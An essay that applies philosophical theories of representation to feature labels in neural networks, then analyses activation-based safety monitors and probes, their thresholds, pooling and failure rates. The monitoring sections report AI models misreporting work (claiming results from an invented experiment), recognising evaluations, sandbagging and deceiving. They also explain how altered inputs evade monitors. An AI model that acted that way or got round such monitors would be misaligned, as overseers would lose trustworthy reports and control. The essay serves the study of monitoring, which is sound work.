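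Ruth Millikan bases a signal's meaning on the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them when the signal coincided with food. On her view, the signal therefore means "frog food", and a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet is making a mistake. Karen Neander disagrees because a frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected them for doing so. They respond to small, dark, moving things. On her view, the signal means "something small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet. The signal would be wrong if, for example, a damaged frog produced it in response to an experimenter's hand.

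The last two columns of the table carry these views over to the network.

| View | What the frog's state means | Is the pellet an error? | What the dog unit represents | Is the altered ship an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Fly or pellet | No | Dog or altered ship | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes | Dog, if later layers use it to recognise dogs | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No | The patterns that training made the unit respond to | No, if the alteration added those patterns |

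Millikan's view protects the label best, but a story by Paul Pietroski shows that the label can then be a poor guide to behaviour. The kimu are imaginary creatures that like the colour red. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and so avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley. Evolution favoured their colour detector only because it kept them away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the detector's state therefore means something like "no snorf here". But if somebody planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk straight to it. Someone who knew only the label "no snorf here" would not predict this. Similarly, if "dog" is the unit's function, fragility can't refute the label, but nobody can use the label to predict the unit's mistakes.

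### Does a trained network have functions?

The reply from function assumes that a unit in a network has a function. Many of these philosophers accept that learning can create functions, as natural selection does. Training resembles both because it keeps changes that improve the network's answers. But the resemblance to natural selection is incomplete, because gradient-based training calculates which way to change each weight instead of trying random variants and keeping the best. Training also rewards right answers but doesn't require any particular unit to detect dogs.

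Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, then used for tasks that no stage was designed for. Nobody has settled which stage, if any, fixes a feature's function. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that theories like Millikan's explain what a state means only inside a system that already puts its states to organised use. Those theories would not cover a feature that nothing downstream uses.

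*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) finds no good reason to believe that deep learning models contain fine-grained representations of their subject matter. If that is right, the dog unit's response to the ship is neither true nor false. The label could still be useful for predicting when the unit responds, but nobody could excuse its wrong predictions as the network's mistakes.

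Harding avoids much of this dispute by having the researcher choose the task. A model's activations represent a property, relative to that task, if they meet three criteria: they carry information about the property, the model uses this information to perform the task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding also turns the last criterion into an experiment. Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher trains several probes to read parts of speech from the activations, and then edits the activations so that the probes' readings move towards "noun". If p is the true answer, g(h) is a probe's reading of the activations h, and a is the edit, the requirement is

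D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h)), for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for how the model reads h.

D measures how far a reading is from the truth. When the truth is certainly "noun", D is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the probe gives "noun", so raising this probability from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces D from 1.61 to 0.11. The edit must also leave readings of other properties roughly unchanged. If the model then becomes more confident that the sentence is grammatical, it was misrepresenting "waltzes" before the edit.

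Researchers disagree about whether the definition of representation should include the capacity for error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, and argues that criteria tied to one task make claims about representation less general and therefore less explanatory. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own account of belief. Harding's experiment can still show whether a particular false activation caused a particular mistake, which makes the disagreement less important for fragility.

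The word "misrepresent" is also hard to apply to an attack. The altered ship is unlike the inputs the network learned from, but nothing in the network has broken when it processes the ship. Harding counts such cases as possible misrepresentations but notes that followers of one version of the functional theory, including Neander, usually would not. On these philosophical accounts, a false activation is therefore not enough to show that a label is false, though this doesn't prove that the label is right.

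### Useful patterns that are not in the scene

The unit may also have responded to an artefact, rather than to a dog or to nothing at all. Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that artefacts are a third possibility besides signal and noise. For example, a lens flare in a photograph carries real information about where the light source is, but much of its appearance comes from the lens, and nothing in the scene has its shape.

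Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps from one level to another, but the sum overshoots next to the jump. With many waves, the overshoot is about 9% of the jump's height, and adding more waves makes it narrower but not much smaller. Whether the overshoot is an error depends on how people interpret it, because they will be right if they read it as a sign that a jump is near but wrong if they read it as the height of the signal.

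Some non-robust features could be artefacts in this sense, meaning that they come partly from how networks process images. Buckner leaves open which ones are, and warns against dismissing a pattern because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may look striking to them. Researchers can investigate by training many different kinds of network on the same data. A pattern that turns up in all of them is less likely to come from the processing. By this test, the evidence is mixed. Newly trained networks learned something true about clean photographs from the perturbations in the next-class experiment, but Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks that learned without labels.

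Buckner also suggests intervening on a pattern to see whether the thing it predicts changes. On a sunny cycling route in Germany, light flickering through the trees used to give Buckner a visual migraine, whose jagged pattern was a perfect sign of that forest. But treating the migraine would not have changed the forest. Similarly, "dog" could be a good prediction, and the dog unit's fragile responses could follow a usable pattern, even if that pattern is not a property of dogs.

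### Labels that hold over a range

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, gives a reason not to treat a label as simply true or false, as the argument so far has done. Woodward argues that a generalisation explains an outcome if it correctly describes how the outcome would change when somebody intervenes on the cause, even if it does so only over a limited range. He borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a driver can establish exactly how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. Hills, headwinds or a change in the engine would disrupt the relation, and a hard enough kick would break the pedal. Woodward calls the relation "relatively fragile", yet it explains the car's speed on the flat road and lets the driver control it.

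By this standard, "dog" can explain a unit's responses to ordinary photographs. Painting out the dog lowers the response, and painting one in raises it. The explanation fails for the altered ship, much as the ideal gas law fails at very high pressures.

It would be a mistake to repair the label by building in the exception. "Responds to dogs, except in attacked images" may be true, but it doesn't tell anyone what the unit will do in an attacked image. Woodward recommends stating the range separately and leaving the generalisation as it is. A real improvement would cover both situations. The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of one mole of gas by PV = RT, where R is a constant. The van der Waals equation,

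(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT,

adds a term for the attraction between molecules (a) and another for their size (b), and it still works in some conditions where the simpler law fails. The counterpart for a unit would be an exact description of the pixel patterns that drive it, like the average of 10,000 values in the task from Tsipras and colleagues.

A label should therefore come with a description of the inputs it covers. For a hypothetical unit, the entry might read: "Dog. The unit has 92% balanced accuracy on unaltered photographs. Its response is stable under random noise of up to eight brightness steps per pixel value, but a search can find a one-step change that reverses it." This would address most of the fair objections based on fragility.

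But the comparison with the car is imperfect, because a driver can see a hill, whereas an altered photograph looks just like an ordinary one. Stating that the label holds only for unaltered photographs makes it accurate, but it still isn't safe to rely on, because people may have no way of telling whether a given photograph has been altered.

False activations and silenced ones also damage a label differently. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) gives the example of Suzy, who throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. The causal claim is insensitive, because the rock would still have shattered the bottle if she had thrown it a moment later or in a slightly stronger wind. If Billy had promised to throw a rock whenever Suzy scratched her nose, her scratching could also cause the bottle to shatter, but this link would fail if Billy were away. Woodward argues that people care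 more about whether the cause would still produce its effect in slightly different circumstances than about whether the effect would still be absent without the cause.

When an altered image of a ship activates a unit labeled "dog", something besides dogs can activate that unit. When altering an image of a dog stops the unit from responding, this undermines the claim that dogs make it respond. Both happened with the "bird head" unit in VGG-16. But how sensitive the link is between the labeled object and the unit's response depends on which changes are considered, since a random change of the same size would hardly affect the response.

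### Sharp responses and fragile ones

Sometimes a feature's response should change a lot after a small change in input. The syllables "ba" and "pa" differ mainly in how soon the voice starts after the lips open. English speakers typically hear "ba" if the delay is shorter than about 25 milliseconds and "pa" if it is longer. Lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 milliseconds therefore changes the syllable they hear, although the same increase from 0 to 20 makes little difference. A unit labelled "pa" should switch on somewhere between 20 and 40 milliseconds, and that sharp response doesn't make it fragile.

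To separate sharpness from fragility, we can write the response as r(p, n), where p is the labelled property and n is everything else about the input. A response is sharp if it changes a lot when p crosses a boundary. It is fragile if it changes a lot when n changes slightly and p stays the same. Changing "now" to "not" in the sentence about drinking water changes p, so a latent for safe water should respond sharply.

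Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) calls a neural response sensitive to a property if the two change together. The response is invariant to something else if it stays the same when that other thing changes and the property does not. A good dog detector is sensitive to dogs and invariant to the weather. But researchers often assess invariance from correlations across the inputs they happen to have. Ordinary photographs almost never vary along the direction that would change a unit's response most, so the unit can look invariant across them and still be fragile.

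The property may also have a blurred boundary. If a change makes a picture of a husky look more like a wolf, the proportion of people who call it a dog might fall from 95% to 50%. If a dog unit's response also halves, that is consistent with human judgement, and only a much larger fall would be a sign of fragility.

### Who made the mistake?

The argument from fragility conflates errors in the model with errors in the explanation. If a false activation makes the rest of the model act as though the property were present, the label is faithful and the model is mistaken. In the ski-resort photograph from Bau and colleagues, units for beds became active and the network classified the scene as a bedroom. Dropping the label "bed" because the picture contains no bed would discard the best available account of that classification. If only the reading tool's output changes and the model behaves as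 before, the error is in the explanation.

The table turns this into a test with four steps, each of which needs its own measurement.

| Question | Measurement | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the labelled property the same before and after the change? | People judge both inputs without knowing how the feature responded | The new response may be correct |
| Did the model's own activations change along the feature's direction? | The size of the shift, compared with how much the activation ordinarily varies between inputs | The reading tool is at fault |
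| Does the model use the feature on ordinary inputs as the label suggests? | Switch the feature off, and compare the effect with that of an equally large random change | The label may describe only a correlation |
| Does the false activation make the model act as though the property had changed? | Reset only this feature to its original value in the altered input, and separately insert the false value into the original input | The label may misdescribe what the feature does |

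If every answer is yes, the label is faithful and the model has made a mistake. The researcher can then search for the smallest perturbation that fools the feature and add it to the label's range. Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a "no" to either of the first two makes the fourth unnecessary, but researchers need not follow it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), which uses similar criteria for brains, points out that researchers move back and forth between the criteria in practice.

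The last two steps need care because almost any damage to a model makes its answers worse. Harding requires the output to change in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing a feature makes the split 50–50, the feature probably carried information about singular and plural. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the feature did something else.

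Overlapping directions also make it harder to change one feature without disturbing others. If resetting a feature has no effect, the input may contain enough other evidence to produce the same answer, so the researcher should repeat the test on inputs where that evidence is weak.

After a change of a few brightness steps, people still see a ship, so the property is unchanged. The dog unit is part of the network, so a change in its response is a change in the model. Switching the unit off on ordinary photographs, as Bau and colleagues did with the ski-resort units, would show whether the network needs it to recognise dogs. The evidence is weakest for the final step, from a unit's false response to the network's wrong answer. The mistaken "bird" answers in the experiment by Dong and colleagues would be expected if the "bird head" unit's false response led to them, but the attacks changed many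 units together. Testing whether one unit was responsible would require resetting that unit alone in the attacked photographs and measuring how often the answer "bird" disappears.

The SAE latent that stopped firing at "hurled" because of the word "Mesozoic" passes the first step, since the labelled property stayed the same. Checking whether the model changed would require the latent's score before the threshold is applied, as well as its final value. A drop from just above the threshold to just below it would suggest that the SAE caused the switch-off, while a collapse in the score would mean that the model's activations had changed. Even then, one would still have to test whether the model uses the latent's direction, and probes for a text's broad topic are too coarse for that.

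A latent also differs from a unit in that the model's later layers never take it as input. The clearest example of a mistaken explanation is the "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short", because the model still represented the word's first letter.

If the label for the inferior temporal (IT) site names a category, the small perturbations that overturned the site's preference didn't change the property the label names. If the label names a kind of contour, we can't tell whether that property changed without measuring how much of the contour the perturbations added. The recordings show that activity near the electrode changed, but not which nearby neurons changed.

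How a false response affects the rest of the brain is largely unknown. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how different fields use the word "representation", cites a causal test by Schalk and colleagues (2017). They electrically stimulated face-selective sites in a patient's brain, and the patient reported seeing illusory faces. This is evidence that later stages use activity at such sites as a sign of a face. Showing that a perturbed IT site misleads the animal would require a similar result for image changes. A monkey trained to report what it sees would have to start reporting the site's preferred category when the perturbed picture appears, and stop when the experimenter returns the site's activity to its original level.

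## Relying on features to monitor a model

A feature-level monitor checks a chosen feature or linear probe while the model runs and raises an alarm when the reading passes a threshold. A feature's label may be good enough for this purpose even if it holds only over a limited range of inputs. How much the feature's fragility matters depends largely on whether anyone is trying to keep the reading low.

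### From activations to an alarm

Suppose a company wants to know when users ask its language model for help with a cyberattack. A monitor can take the model's activation vector at each token of a request, from one layer, and turn it into a score. With an SAE, the score is the strength of a latent with a label such as "harmful request". With a linear probe, it is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, using weights learned from labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes of this kind for Google's language model. These probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations.

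The monitor then pools the token scores into one score for the whole prompt. In long prompts, taking the average can miss a harmful request, while taking the maximum can cause false alarms. Suppose ordinary tokens score about −1, the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 5, and the alarm sounds when the pooled score is above 0. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the average is 2 and the alarm sounds. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9997 and the alarm doesn't sound. The maximum is 5 in both cases, so it would trigger the alarm. But if one ordinary token in a million scores above 0 by chance, the maximum will also raise a false alarm on 0.01% of harmless 100-token prompts and about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

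A monitor also needs a threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on a request unrelated to security counted ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will catch 95 attacks in a million requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

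Finally, somebody has to decide what an alarm triggers. Blocking the reply would be a poor choice for that monitor, since about 99% of its alarms are false. Sending the request to a slower, more accurate detector or to a person might be reasonable.

A probe with a good overall score may still have no usable threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for deceptive behaviour by AI agents by running transcripts from Gemini through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and reading that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, so it nearly always ranked a transcript with falsification above one without. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

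### Audits of saved transcripts

Fragility does the least harm in an offline audit, where researchers examine transcripts they have already collected. They can check a feature's reading against other evidence, and a wrong reading mostly wastes their time.

Anthropic reports such audits in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used SAE features, "emotion vectors" (directions that track emotions) and tools that put activations into words. Peiris (2026) points out that Anthropic did not report the two main toolkits, emotion vectors and SAE features, together on the episodes that matter most for alignment. The results therefore leave open whether the vectors track something like emotions that drive the model's behaviour or are a crude summary of a richer representation of the situation. Applying the emotion probes to the episodes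 of strategic concealment would help settle this.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) relies on natural language autoencoders instead of individual features. In this method, one copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. They found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and checked their audit findings with other methods.

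Two cases from the Mythos 5.1 audit show how much such checks matter. In a coding session, the model reported that one version of a game-playing program had won "in my runs", and the descriptions of its activations at those words referred to an invented experiment. The transcript supports this description, because the model had no tools for running code. In the other case, the model was talking to a simulated user who had become dependent on it, and the descriptions referred to a graded exercise although nobody had mentioned grading. The only support in the transcript came much later, when the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a test.

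Anthropic applied this method mostly to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, from an early snapshot of the model. The findings are useful leads, but we can't use them to estimate how often the method would miss a problem in transcripts that nothing else had flagged.

Audits also suggest that activations in tests may differ from those in ordinary use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in the November audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or more means that a judge model linked internal signs of recognising a test to a concrete choice the audited model made. The post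 objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this recognition changed the model's behaviour. A related problem is that a monitor's threshold, if chosen on test transcripts, may not suit the activations in real use.

### Latents against linear probes

A live monitor of ordinary traffic has to work without a researcher checking each reading. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE latents with linear probes as monitors for harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected latents to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

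They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Both sets included some disguised harmful requests, but the disguises in the test set were different. Both also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in that text.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A combination of around 20 latents could, but it generalized less well to the unfamiliar examples than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

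Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations had an AUROC only about 0.002 lower than that of a probe trained on the activations themselves when both were tested on familiar examples. The gap was 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar examples. Testing only on familiar inputs can therefore hide the loss of information that a monitor needs.

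The latents were more useful for inspecting the data. One latent separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones very well, but only because it responded to question marks and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training the probes, so the SAEs helped improve the probes they were compared with. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods without SAEs could identify such flaws about as well.

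A linear probe is therefore the better default for a live monitor. But its good result covers only the collections and disguises in that test, and other probes have done much worse on inputs not designed to fool them.

### Failures on new kinds of ordinary input

One example is Apollo Research's 2025 probe for deception, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes as a linear classifier trained on simple facts by comparing a model's activations under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest. The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). It also sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

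Natarajan and colleagues used the same default instructions to train a probe for Gemma 2 9B, then tested it on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was explicitly told to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. On a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, it scored 0.374, so it usually ranked an honest reply as more deceptive than a dishonest one.

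The activations did contain the missing information, since probes trained and tested on the same collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. But the direction that the probe had learned failed to carry over. Changing the instructions used in training mattered far more than changing the facts or the layer, and the best set of instructions differed between kinds of deception. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and picking the best probe for each collection after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it, though this would help only with kinds that somebody has thought of.

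Kramár and colleagues found an even larger failure caused by prompt length. They trained probes on short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then placed harmful requests among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The table compares three of their probes with a language model instructed to classify the same prompts.

| Detector | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, disguised attacks |
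|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe that keeps the highest token scores | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Probe that keeps the highest-scoring run of ten tokens | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The first two rows show the same weaknesses as the invented example. Averaging the scores missed the request when other code surrounded it, while keeping the highest scores produced false alarms on almost half of the long harmless prompts. Scoring short runs of tokens largely solved both problems, even though the training data contained no long prompts. Nobody had searched for code that would hide the request, so these were failures of generalisation, and a better design could fix them.

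In the last column, unlike the others, the researchers had disguised the requests on purpose. The probe that handled length well missed 42.5% of them. This is not a worst-case figure, because the researchers made only one disguised version of each request and did not search for the version each detector was most likely to miss.

### When someone wants the alarm to stay silent

Monitors can fail when someone optimises inputs, or the model's training, to avoid setting them off. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how monitors perform in these cases, as a calculation with invented rates shows.

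Suppose a monitor catches 95% of ordinary harmful requests and 10% of deliberately altered ones. If a share p of the harmful requests is altered, the monitor catches

95% × (1 − p) + 10% × p.

If a feature-based monitor catches 95% of the unaltered inputs it should flag but only 10% of the altered ones, its overall catch rate is 94.15% when 1% of those inputs are altered. A company that measured the catch rate on its own traffic would see a drop of less than one percentage point and could easily take it for noise. When 10% are altered, the rate is 86.5%.

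In ordinary traffic, p depends on how a large number of people happen to behave, and last month's figure may be a fair guide to next month's. A person who wants to avoid the alarm can choose p for their own requests and make it as high as 100%. The figure of 94.15% does not apply to those requests, however rare such people are.

### What the safeguards can do

A developer can at least publish the range of inputs on which a monitor has worked. For the third probe in the table, the developer might report that it catches about 91% of short attacks, 97% of attacks in very long prompts and 58% of attacks disguised in one particular way. These separate figures are much more informative than a single accuracy figure, and other developers would know from them not to use the probe on, say, spoken requests without new tests. Publishing the range does not stop anyone from sending inputs outside it.

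Measuring sensitivity before deployment addresses that more directly, provided that the test searches for changes to a request that make the monitor fail. Random rewording is not enough, since it missed the weaknesses that Li and colleagues found in SAE latents by searching. The search has to target the monitor itself, including its pooling and threshold, and people have to confirm that the altered requests still ask for the same thing. Even if the test finds no failures, the monitor may still be fragile, because a poor search can miss them.

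The developer can then train the monitor on the failures, which can work very well for a known change in the inputs. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained on short prompts, but only 1.3% when its training included long prompts. Adding the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, and it reduced the share of disguised attacks the probe missed only from 43.4% to 35.5%. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Text also has no natural measure of perturbation size, which makes it harder to say what such training has covered.

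Combining detectors helps to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Take three monitors, again with invented rates, each of which fails on 90% of altered inputs. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

of altered inputs, so at least one of them catches 27.1%. If they share a weakness, all three may fail on the same 90%, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Even in the best possible case, where no two of them catch the same input, they catch 30%.

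A combination of three monitors can look very effective on ordinary inputs. If each one independently misses 5% of attacks, all three miss only about one attack in 8,000. But false alarms add up, so three monitors that each flag 1% of harmless requests could together flag almost 3%.

Detectors are hard to make independent when they all read the same activations. A change in the model's activations can affect both an SAE latent and a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues could not combine SAE probes with simpler methods in a way that consistently beat combinations of the simpler methods alone. They measured ordinary accuracy and did not test altered inputs, but the result gives little reason to expect much extra protection from adding an SAE. A detector that reads the text itself is a better candidate for an independent check. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes a mixture of detectors and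 other safeguards, with classifiers that read activations used alongside the model's own refusals, other safety classifiers and offline detection.

How the detectors are connected also matters. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which a language model judges only the requests that get an inconclusive score from the probe. This saves a lot of money, but if the probe gives a harmful request a confidently low score, the request never reaches the language model, and the cascade is no safer than the probe alone.

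### What an alarm and a silence are worth

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the chance that a request is harmful after the monitor checks it, for the two hypothetical catch rates used earlier.

| Share of harmful requests caught | Chance of harm after an alarm | Chance of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 0.91% |

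When the monitor catches 95%, the absence of an alarm reduces the chance of harm about twentyfold, from 1% to 0.05%. When it catches 10%, the absence of an alarm barely changes that chance, while an alarm still makes harm about nine times as likely. The second row applies if the requests may have been altered to avoid the monitor. In that case, an alarm is still a good reason to look more closely, but the absence of one is a poor reason to skip that check.

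Developers increasingly acknowledge the limits of monitoring in their own reports. In a correction to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the limitations of the company's monitoring. The same caution applies when a "deception" latent is inactive. The model may be honest, the latent may not cover the kind of deception involved, or the SAE may have failed to capture something the model represents.

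### The case for cheap, imperfect monitors

Weak monitors can still be useful, because the realistic alternative is often to check much less. Having a second language model of similar ability read every request could double the cost of running the service. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes have error rates similar to those of a language model classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When a probe passed about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

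Such a monitor can catch the many people who don't try to hide what they want. It may also catch some who do, if they need repeated attempts. If each altered request has an independent 10% chance of triggering the alarm, someone who sends 20 of them has an 88% chance of triggering it at least once. If all 20 exploit the same weakness, the chance could stay close to 10%. A developer benefits from these repeated chances only by tracking alarms across a user's conversations. OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from multiple conversations.
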